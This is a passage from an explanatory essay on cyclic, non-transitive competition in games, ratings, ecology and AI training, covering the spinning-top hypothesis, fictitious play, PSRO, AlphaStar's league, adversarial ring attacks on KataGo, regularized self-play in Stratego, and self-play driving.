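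The best response to any strategy is the point on the disc's rim a quarter turn clockwise from it. A player who keeps switching to the best response to its own last strategy returns to its starting point after four changes. Each new version beats the previous one by the widest possible margin, but its average payoff against the whole disc is always zero. The center ties with every strategy. The largest possible wins and losses both grow with distance from the center, and on a disc of radius 1 a strategy's exploitability equals that distance.

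### The spinning top

Few real games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of strategies of that skill that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards both ends.

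"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that people stay interested in a game if practice makes them better and there are several styles to choose from. A mediocre player's style has strengths and gaps, so the result depends a lot on who the opponent is. Strong players have fewer gaps, so style matters less. Styles also vary less among the weakest players, because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

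They proved one part of this, that very long cycles exist, using games that last long enough for players to signal to each other through their moves. Suppose each player can send *n* bits of information while either player can still win. One can then number 2ⁿ strategies and write down any table of who should beat whom. Each strategy signals its number, reads its opponent's, looks up the result in the table, and plays to win or lose accordingly. The table can therefore be a cycle that contains all 2ⁿ strategies.

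In Go, each player can place stones on one half of the board in any order. Each half has 180 points, so the order of a player's moves can encode more than 1,000 bits, and Black can then resign or play on. Go therefore has cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough to produce any table of wins and losses among 47 strategies. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move decides the game. The estimate for ten minutes of a modern video game such as StarCraft is at least 36,000 bits.

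As Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, no sensible player would use these strategies, because they require spending half the game sending codes and then often losing on purpose. The proof shows that the middle of the spinning top is enormously wide, but it doesn't show how often real competitors get caught in cycles there.

### Testing the shape

To measure the width at each level, Czarnecki and colleagues used Nash clustering. They found the Nash equilibrium of the whole payoff table and put the strategies it uses in the top cluster. They then removed those strategies, found the equilibrium of the rest, and repeated this until no strategies remained. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any cluster below it. Large clusters indicate cycles. In the example above, all three designs form one cluster when the margins are 7, 7 and 1, but each design is its own cluster when all three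 margins are 3.

They applied the method to nine games: Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, 3×3 Hex, tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so they had to sample them. For the eight board games, they generated 2,000 computer players that looked between zero and nine moves ahead or ran different numbers of simulated games. They made 50 versions of each setting, with different random choices, and many of the players tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system.

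All nine games showed the spinning-top shape, but some games that theorists invented did not. In Blotto, where each player secretly divides a fixed number of units among several fields and tries to win as many fields as possible, the clusters kept growing with skill. Any predictable division loses to a division made to beat it, so better players have to mix more strategies. Outside games, Blotto may matter more than the spinning-top shape, because rivals who secretly split a budget across several fronts are playing something close to it.

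The nine games may be weak evidence. All but StarCraft II are tiny. A computer that searches a 3×3 board deeply finds much the same moves every time, while one that searches only a little fills in with random moves, so the sampling method may itself produce variety in the middle and uniformity at the top. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the StarCraft shape reflects how AlphaStar trained. Later agents learned to beat the earliest ones, which never learned to defend themselves and so look as if they were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues also found the same shape in tables of random numbers, where each strategy got a random rating plus random noise. Most random ratings fall near the middle, so most of the cycles do too, and a spinning top can appear simply because there are more middling strategies.

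### How many rivals it takes to stop cycling

Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how much a learner has to remember to get past the cycles. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average, which made the test hard. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which varied from game to game, the population reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in a game with no cycles, where each player has a single rating, but no size was enough in the disc game.

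The explanation is easiest to see if every strategy on a higher level beats every strategy below it. A newcomer that beats every member of the population must then come from the same level as the best members or a higher one. If the population already contains every strategy on that level, the newcomer must come from a higher one, because no strategy beats itself. A population of only rock can give way to paper, then scissors, then rock again, but only something that beats all three can replace a population that contains all three. Requiring new Core War programs to face all the earlier champions works in the same way.

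### Chess and Xiangqi players

Computer players may not resemble people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) studied human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They used more than a billion records from two online chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month. They grouped players by rating, treated each group as one strategy, and calculated how each group scored against every other, averaging over both colors. They then used Nash clustering and counted the three-way cycles.

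Both measures peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020. Most players are in this range, and many complain of being stuck there. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may be part of the reason, since a player at this level has to learn to answer many styles before moving up. In their simulated learning test, populations of 50 or more bands stopped cycling.

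The evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests, because players were grouped into rating bands rather than by style of play. Players rated 1500 include both attackers and defenders, and averaging over them hides the cycles of most interest, those between styles. Some of the cycles that do appear may be noise. Under the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings, a player rated 10 points higher has about a 51.4% chance of winning. After 1,200 games between groups 10 points apart, the weaker group would still be ahead about one time in six, and a few such reversals are enough to create a cycle. Where the sample had no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score that Elo predicts, which can never produce a cycle. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, so the method would tend to find fewer cycles there even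 if they were just as common in real play.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to just over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform and also found the most cycles at middling ratings. The same doubts apply more strongly because the sample is much smaller. With 50 rating bands, for example, there would be 1,225 pairs of bands and an average of only about eight games per pair.

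Li and colleagues also looked for a cycle among three versions of a program trained by self-play. The first beat the second in 62% of games, and the second beat the third in 54%. The paper then reports that the second beat the first in 63%, which contradicts the first result and is presumably a misprint for the third beating the first. Each pair played at least 100 games. If they played about that many, 54% is within one standard error of an even score, so the cycle is plausible but not established.

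### Ratings can fail without any cycles

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that a poor fit between ratings and results, which can look like evidence of cycles, often has another cause. Elo assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same to C, then A should beat C nine times for every loss. A game can have a clear order, with no cycles, without following this rule.

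They describe a case with three players, in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others and player 2 crushes player 3. If player 1 wins 55% of its games against each opponent, player 2 wins 95% of its games against player 3, and each pair plays 100 games, then player 1 wins 110 in total, player 2 wins 140 and player 3 wins 50. When every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks players by total wins, so it ranks player 2 first and wrongly predicts that player 2 will beat player 1. If player 1 redesigned itself to raise its rating, it would copy player 2 and then lose to its old design 55% of the time.

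Bertrand and colleagues' alternative to Elo gives each player two numbers. It relies on a general result that any table of win probabilities, once converted to log odds, is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. A disc game is fully cyclic if the center of the disc lies inside the smallest convex shape that encloses all the players; if the center lies outside, the players have a strict order. The researchers apply this test to the largest disc game in the table to decide whether the contest is mainly transitive or mainly cyclic. They report that their scores predicted results in real games better than Elo did, and they conclude that those games are transitive. If they are right, much of what Elo ratings miss is uneven margins between players whose order is clear.

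### Why similar competitors form hierarchies

Cycles are easy to construct but seem uncommon in practice. Majority voting can produce cycles among candidates, but they are rare in real elections. In *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, Cebra and Strang (2024) offer the general explanation that competitors are often similar. They assume that payoffs change smoothly with the competitors' traits, so payoffs among similar competitors are almost linear in those traits. Linear payoffs are differences between ratings, which cannot form a cycle. A cycle requires the effect of one competitor's traits to depend on its opponent's, and this interaction shrinks faster than the rating differences as competitors become more alike. Halving the spread of traits halves the rating differences but cuts the cyclic payoffs to about a quarter. As the spread goes to zero, the probability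 that the group forms a strict hierarchy goes to one.

This holds even in the disc game. Take competitors within 0.1 of the point (0.8, 0). If two of them differ from that point by *a* and *b*, the payoff of the one at *a* is:

0.8 × (b₂ − a₂) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

The first term, a difference in ratings, can be as large as 0.16, while the second, which is cyclic, never exceeds 0.01. The center of the disc is well outside this group, so the group's members also have a strict order under Bertrand and colleagues' rule. Close neighbors can therefore be ranked consistently even in a contest that is entirely cyclic overall.

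The exception is a group gathered around the center of the disc, where the rating term disappears and only the cyclic one is left. Cebra and Strang show that the same thing happens wherever no small change gives an advantage over the current type. Such a point is a balanced equilibrium, and natural selection can lead a population to it. In their model of a population evolving without mutation, the competitors become more alike, but the ratio of the cyclic part to the rest stays fixed. Cycles of this kind need at least two traits, since with a single trait the leading interaction is zero.

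The theory therefore gives some reason to doubt that cycles disappear among the strongest competitors, who may be near such a balanced point. Weak opponents have also beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies that fail against human amateurs.

The result favors small steps for an agent choosing how much to change. If its rivals resemble it, a small change that beats one of them will probably beat most of them, while a large change may take it where the old ratings no longer apply. But small steps are safe only against rivals that are nearby and changing at a similar pace, and offer no protection against an old or distant design that comes back. On the rim of the disc, an agent could move clockwise in steps of 10 degrees, beat its previous version by 0.17 each time, and be back at its original design after 36 steps. Halfway around, it would only tie with that design, and three quarters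 of the way around it would lose to it by the largest possible margin, much as the yeast lost to its founder.

### Plants, soil bacteria and yeast

Ecologists look for cycles because they could explain why so many species live side by side without the best one taking over. Results for plants conflict. Santiago Soliveres and colleagues reported in 2015 that cycles occurred at more than 65% of the dryland and grassland sites they examined, and that the sites with cycles had more species. Oscar Godoy and colleagues found far fewer cycles in 2017. Only 15–19% of the 816 possible trios among 18 annual plants formed a cycle, and none of those cycles was enough to keep all three species alive.

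Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Soliveres and colleagues inferred which species outcompete which from how abundant they were at each site, but abundance also depends on soil, grazing and chance. Godoy and colleagues built their models from competition measured in the field. Godoy and colleagues also counted individual trios, whereas a site can count as having cycles if only a few of its species form one. If a coin flip decided who wins each pairing, a quarter of all trios would form cycles, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. The annual plants formed fewer cycles than that, but not dramatically fewer.

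In 2017, Higgins and colleagues competed pairs of bacterial strains that live together in soil and found a stable hierarchy without rock-paper-scissors cycles. The colicin experiments used *E. coli* strains that researchers chose because they formed a cycle, so the two results are compatible if cycles exist among bacteria but are uncommon in strains not chosen for them.

Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, grew more than 300 natural strains of baker's yeast together for months in six media, with 20 replicate cultures in each. Every two days, they moved a small part of each culture to fresh medium, for up to about 720 generations. Each strain had its own DNA barcode, which let them track its share of the culture. They estimated the strains' initial fitness from the first few transfers and then checked which strains remained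 at the end.

In two of the media, a single strain took over all 20 copies within five transfers. In a third, one strain was the only survivor above 1% in every copy. The other three media ended with three to five strains above 1%, in proportions that varied from copy to copy. Every survivor in the long runs had been in the top 5% for initial fitness in its medium. In a community full of strong cycles, early leaders should instead have fallen behind as the strains they beat disappeared and the strains that beat them spread.

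The outcome among the leading strains was harder to predict. Strains sometimes swapped places after 200 or 300 generations, and one recovered from a share below 0.1%, apparently because of a new mutation. Most of the evolved strains that were tested did better than their ancestors in separate competition against a common opponent, though Khristich and colleagues could not rule out that some strains' fitness changed with their frequency. Early fitness narrowed the field from over 300 strains to a handful, and new adaptations helped decide which of those did best.

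However, the experiment was not designed to find cycles. Khristich and colleagues left out every strain that produced a killer toxin, which had made the earlier yeast lineage lose to its ancestor. They also measured initial fitness within the mixture, so it reflects how well each strain did against the rivals present at the start. Most of the diversity disappeared in the first ten transfers, which overlap with the period used to measure fitness. Strains that went extinct that early could not benefit when the mix of rivals changed.

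## Self-play and leagues: training against rivals that keep changing

Unlike a wild lizard, a game-playing program trains against rivals that its developers choose. The simplest choice is the program's own latest version, a method called self-play. This opponent is always about as strong as the program, so the program can always learn from it. Self-play has produced chess and Go programs far stronger than any person. Because the program changes as fast as it can to beat its latest version, self-play is also a good test of whether very aggressive self-optimization is self-defeating.

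### How plain self-play goes in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always switched to the best response to its latest copy would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, like the population of one described earlier. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see steady progress, but the program's exploitability would stay at 1, the highest possible value.

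Real training changes a program gradually, but small steps don't lead it to the equal mix. In a simple version of such training, the program multiplies the probability of each move by e^(η × payoff), where the payoff is what the move earns against the current copy and η sets the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. From 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, a step with η = 1 leads to about 58% rock, 29% paper and 13% scissors. The product of the three probabilities, which is largest at the equal mix, falls from 0.0240 to 0.0218.

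The product of the three probabilities falls at every step. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the multiplications leave the product unchanged, but they push the sum of the probabilities above 1, so rescaling shrinks all three. The program therefore spirals away from the equal mix. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe the same problem in games where one side knows something the other doesn't or both move at once. Policy gradient methods, which shift probability towards actions that led to wins, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in such games unless developers take precautions. Some other learning methods always choose the action with the highest estimated value, so they cannot play a mixed strategy.

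### Responding to the whole past

One remedy is to train against every earlier version instead of only the latest one. George Brown proposed this in 1951 as fictitious play. In each round, the player finds the best response to the average of all its past strategies, then includes that response in the average for the next round.

| Past strategies (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response to their average | Exploitability of the average |
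|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 0 | Paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Rock or scissors | 1/6 |

If the player breaks ties by switching moves, the exploitability of the average after *n* rounds is 1/*n*, so after 100 rounds even the best opponent gains only 0.01 points a game against it. The newest strategy is still a single move that loses every game to the right reply. The player therefore has to play the average, which means keeping all its past strategies and picking one at random before each game. In a complicated game, each round also requires training a program against a long list of opponents, most of which it already beats.

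Fictitious play gives every past strategy the same weight, whether or not it still matters. The double oracle method, published in 2003, works out how much weight each one deserves. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend this method to games too complex to solve exactly. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) describe PSRO as alternating between game-theoretic analysis and deep reinforcement learning, which means training a neural network by trial and error. One round has four steps:

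1. Play every program in the population against every other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Compute the Nash equilibrium of that table, which is a mix of the existing programs.
3. Train a new program to beat this mix.
4. Add the new program to the population and start again.

With only rock in the population, the new program plays paper. With rock and paper in the population, the equilibrium is paper alone, because paper beats rock, so the new program plays scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is an equal mix, which no new program can beat, so the search ends. The cycle cannot start again because the population keeps its old members.

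PSRO finds the exact answer here in three rounds, but it does worse than fictitious play before then. After two rounds its mix is pure paper, with an exploitability of 1, while the fictitious-play average has reached 1/2. Larger games may take far more rounds. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm published exponential lower bounds for the double oracle method in 2024, and each round of PSRO requires training another program.

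### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar combined ordinary self-play with a version of fictitious play, and added agents whose only purpose was to find weaknesses. It played StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races with different units, Protoss, Terran or Zerg. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the system in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

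Every agent first learned to imitate people by training on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The agents then improved by trial and error, but DeepMind penalized them for straying too far from human play and sometimes rewarded them for constructing things in the same order as a human player. Vinyals and colleagues explain why using the example of an agent that has learned to fight on the ground. Building aircraft helps only after thousands of well-chosen steps, and any clumsy attempt makes the agent play worse, so it would almost never learn to use aircraft by itself.

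Twelve agents then trained for 44 days. For each race there was one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new player in the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

**Main agents** were the ones meant to play people. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, which is ordinary self-play. Another 50% were against all the past players in the league, with more games against those that beat them most often. The last 15% were against past main exploiters and old main players that the agent could no longer beat. Main agents never went back to an earlier state.

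**Main exploiters** trained only against the current main agents, unless they won fewer than 20% of their games. In that case, they played some games against older, weaker versions until they improved. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy and reset the agent to the imitation stage.

**League exploiters** trained against all past players to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. The system saved a copy of an exploiter when it beat every player in more than 70% of games or when its time ran out, and then reset the exploiter with a probability of 25%.

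The resets kept the exploiters from becoming good all-round players. After each reset, an exploiter started again from human-like play and looked for whatever beat its current opponents, so it could quickly find a specialist strategy, even if that strategy would lose to many other opponents. The main agents then had to learn to beat that strategy too.

DeepMind modified how fictitious play chooses past opponents. If *x* is an agent's win rate against an old player, the chance of meeting that player is proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats three old players in 100%, 90% and 50% of games. With *p* = 2 the weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so it plays 96% of its games against the third player, 4% against the second and none against the first. Fictitious play would give each a third. The modified rule pushes the agent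 to improve its worst result instead of its average, which matters in a cyclical game because an agent with a good average can still lose every game to one opponent.

### What the exploiters added

DeepMind tested the parts of this system in smaller experiments that used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and shorter training. Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues each choose their best mix of players, so 50% is an even match. Elo measures the strength of only the main agents.

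| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

By the paper's rating formula, a 284-point lead means winning roughly 70% of games. The gain in relative population performance is far larger, as one would expect if exploiters mainly remove weaknesses. The Elo figures may slightly overstate the full league's strength, because the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from a full league run, and a league with exploiters has trained against similar opponents.

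DeepMind also compared ways of choosing opponents when the league had only main agents. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past selves |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1273 | 70% |
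| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the best method, 21 points behind. But an agent trained by it typically lost more than half its games to some earlier version of itself, just as the evolved yeast often lost to its founder. Fictitious play fixed this forgetting but was 376 points weaker than plain self-play, because the agent spent so many games on opponents it already beat. The combination kept the strength and fixed the forgetting, so a competitor does not necessarily have to improve more slowly to avoid cycling through the same strategies, but it does have to keep its old rivals and practice against them.

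In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. They counted a trio as a cycle only if each member won at least 70% of its games against the next. Nearly 900 players form about 120 million trios, so if the count covers all of them, about 2.5% were cycles. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and main exploiters became less successful as training went on, so the main agents' side of the league looks like an arms race.

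Much of the variety in AlphaStar's strategies came from human data. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without that data reached an Elo of only 149, compared with 936 for pure imitation and 1540 for the full training method. Imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of human players on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and the final version ranked above 99.8%.

### Opponents who get to know the agent

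AlphaStar played its ranked games under anonymous accounts, against opponents who mostly met it once. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games don't directly measure how easily people could exploit it over repeated games. This is a large gap in the evidence, because a main agent's strategy is fixed after training and its opponents can study it.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points to recorded games in which strong players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the Cannon Rush, in which a player builds gun towers next to the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what the opponent was building, so it noticed such attacks late.

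When Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale, the exploiters found fewer weaknesses as training continued. An exploiter that starts from ordinary human play and searches freely has little chance against a strong main agent, so the researchers directed the exploiters toward particular strategies. Some started as copies of the current main agent and concentrated on one of its best strategies, while others practiced strategies that the main agent carried out badly. The agents also learned to predict what the opponent was building and received a reward for scouting. After ten days of training with the same computing power, the main agent of the new system, ROA-Star, won 44% of its games against its worst opponent in either league, compared with 1% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. The two main agents' average win rates were much closer, at 84% and 70%.

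ROA-Star then played 20 games against each of three professionals, who were free to look for its weaknesses. It beat one 12–8 and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, because nobody found a strategy that kept beating it. But its win rate fell as the professionals learned. It won at least three of the first five games against each of them, so it won at most seven of the last fifteen against the two who drew. ROA-Star had not become weaker, but its opponents had adapted to it, and a longer series might have turned the draws into losses.

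### Nine rounds of attack and defense in Go

Go is a harder test of whether self-play can produce a player without weaknesses, because the best programs are much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

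Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. They then trained a second attacker, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move, which is more than enough for KataGo to beat the best human players. Even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays above 99% until just before the capture.

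The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but people can copy its trick. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions like those in the attack. The old attacker stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits, using a variation of the same attack.

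In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to anticipate attacks by training a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained until it beat the new defender or used up its computing budget. The defender played 18% of its training games against the frozen attacker and the rest against itself, so that it wouldn't forget ordinary Go.

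Within this contest, each new defender typically beat every earlier attacker when it used at least 16 visits, and the attackers could also beat all the earlier defenders. This was an arms race as defined in the opening section, and testing against old opponents would have shown steady progress on both sides.

Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, and its training used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender's. The defender's total must include KataGo's original training, because within the nine rounds finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The new attacker used another version of the ring trick. A person could stop each version about equally easily, but the defender had apparently learned individual versions rather than the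 idea behind them.

The defense made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits the fresh attacker won only 4% of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended program. But the ninth-round attacker, which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

Two other defenses also failed. The official KataGo of May 2024, after much more practice with ring positions, still lost 56% of games to a new attacker at 65,536 visits. Another attacker got KataGo to give away two stones and then be barred from recapturing by the rule against repeating a position. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. That makes the network's design an unlikely cause, and they suspect self-play itself. A program that plays only opponents with the same strengths and blind spots is unlikely to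 reach positions that neither side would choose.

Self-play can therefore fail because a program cycles among strategies it has already met or because it never meets a strategy that beats it. Fictitious play and PSRO solve the first problem. In theory they also solve the second, because they require an exact best response in every round. In practice, training finds only an approximate best response, so it can miss a whole family of attacks. Exploiters help by deliberately searching for such attacks, but the final defender in Go could still be beaten after nine rounds of training against them.

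### Does Go fit the spinning top?

The ring attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang, Gleave and colleagues see this cycle as evidence against the spinning top hypothesis, which holds that cycles become rarer near the highest level of play. They argue that under this hypothesis, a player as strong as KataGo should be nearly free of cycles.

The Nash clustering described earlier makes the conflict look even worse. If KataGo always beats an amateur, the amateur always beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo 97% of the time, the Nash equilibrium uses KataGo and the attacker 34% of the time each and the amateur 32%, so all three belong to the top cluster. But adding the Go expert who knows the trick would presumably leave the expert alone at the top, because the expert can beat KataGo with the trick and could presumably beat the other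 two with ordinary play.

KataGo was therefore not near perfect play, despite its strength against normal opponents. The Go results don't settle whether cycles disappear close to perfect play, but they do show that beating every known rival is poor evidence that a player has reached the narrow upper part of the spinning top. One finding does fit the hypothesis, since the ring attack works less often the more KataGo searches.

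AlphaStar's main agents formed only 200 cycles among themselves, which fits the narrow top but could also be due to their similarity. Main agents of the same race were successive versions of one agent, and similar competitors tend to form hierarchies even in cyclical games. The exploiters differed more from the rest of the league, and nearly all the cycles included at least one of them.

### Simpler methods

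Leagues are expensive. AlphaStar trained each of its twelve agents on 32 specialized processors for 44 days. Since then, researchers have found a much cheaper way to stop the spiral, called regularization, which pulls the program towards a fixed reference strategy, usually one that gives every action the same probability. One such method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new strategy π to maximize:

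(average payoff of π) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current strategy)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first penalty, with strength α, keeps π close to the reference strategy ρ. The second keeps π close to the current strategy, so a larger η allows larger steps.

In rock-paper-scissors, this update multiplies each probability by e^(η × payoff), as before, and then moves all three closer together. Near the equal mix, each step multiplies the program's distance from that mix by √(1 + η²/3)/(1 + αη). Without regularization, α is zero and the distance always grows. With α = 0.1, it shrinks as long as η is less than about 0.62. Regularization therefore works much like mutation in the earlier rock-paper-scissors models, but only if η is small enough relative to α.

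In most games, the best strategy doesn't give every action the same probability, so a constant pull toward equal probabilities also keeps the program somewhat away from that strategy. A designer can start with a strong pull and large steps, then reduce both together.

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They hypothesized that ordinary policy gradient methods, which already include a similar pull and limits on step size, would do as well as methods based on fictitious play or PSRO if properly tuned. They chose five games small enough to compute the exact best response to any strategy, including versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In each game, they ran seven methods with 50 settings each, three times per setting, then ran each method's best five settings ten more times, for 7,000 runs in total. The original PSRO was mostly uncompetitive,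 the neural-network version of fictitious play usually did worse than the ordinary methods, and none of the more elaborate methods outperformed the ordinary ones.

Rudolph and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious play, and all methods were still improving when training stopped. They also expected the result, although they published every run. None of the seven methods was a league with exploiters. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since reported a modified policy gradient method with at least 15% lower exploitability than the standard ones, for about 5% more computation.

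The strongest evidence that the simple approach works on a large scale comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Ataraxos with regularized self-play, gradually weakening the regularization and reducing the step size, and let it search ahead during games. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas an earlier industrial effort had cost millions and fallen short of the best humans.

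Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and earned more money for every win. AlphaStar's evaluation lacked this kind of repeated play, and Ataraxos did much better in it than ROA-Star had. The game itself may have helped, because good Stratego requires a lot of randomness, which leaves an opponent fewer regular habits to learn. The same techniques produced a program that beat three of the top four players of Barrage, a faster version of Stratego, over four series of 50 games.

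Plain self-play has also done well in Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It ranked first on the public ladder every week for two months and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters over training played better than the latest version. Like fictitious play, this method averages over the past, but it needs only one network.

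Simple methods thus seem able to replace a league for stopping cycles, at least in games like these, but it is less clear that they can replace exploiters for finding blind spots. In Rudolph and colleagues' small games, a computer can check every possible reply and so find any weakness. In Stratego and Generals.io the evidence consists mainly of games against people, and KataGo did well against people for years before a trained attacker exposed a weakness. A similar attack on Ataraxos would be a much stronger test than a match against another champion.

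### Driving among copies of oneself

Self-play has also spread to driving, where the other road users are not trying to win. The best-known system, Gigaflow, learned entirely in simulation, without examples of human driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that Gigaflow covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometers in ten days. According to *SHRED* (2026), the same program controlled all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

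A driver trained among copies of itself may adapt too closely to their behavior. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained drivers through self-play for up to 100 billion steps. With a simple reward, they almost never caused a collision when the surrounding cars ran the same program. They did worse in traffic controlled by a standard rule-based model, and more training did not close the gap. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) found that its drivers relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, although they crossed intersections without collisions in purpose-built test scenarios. In *DriveZero* (2026), drivers that trained with up to ten copies of themselves did no better on average than one that trained alone among recorded and rule-based traffic, even after twice as many training updates.

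Gigaflow varied the rivals by changing the reward weights during training, so that the same program learned to drive in many styles and to meet all of them on the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes this method as highly effective but resource-intensive. The method serves much the same purpose as AlphaStar's exploiters, but one program plays all the roles.

Others keep the program's behavior close to that of people. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards its drivers for behaving like a model trained on human driving, since a driver that only maximizes its own reward may behave in ways that people can't predict. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that such a system needs a separate reference model, and that training directly on human examples ties the program to the driving in those examples. The pull towards human driving has the same form as the pull towards equal probabilities in Stratego, which stops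 the program from repeatedly adjusting to its own last move, but its purpose is to keep the program compatible with drivers who never trained with it.

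## Specialists against generalists

A driving program that trains only among its own copies becomes a specialist without anyone intending it. Competitors also specialize on purpose, because a design made for one opponent usually does better against it than a general design would. Either kind of specialist can do badly when the opponent changes or a different one appears.

Take again a rock-paper-scissors rival that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper earns 0.25 a game against it, while the equal mix earns nothing. If the rival notices and switches to scissors, paper loses 1 every game. With a chance *q* that the rival has already switched, paper earns on average:

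0.25 × (1 − *q*) − 1 × *q* = 0.25 − 1.25*q*

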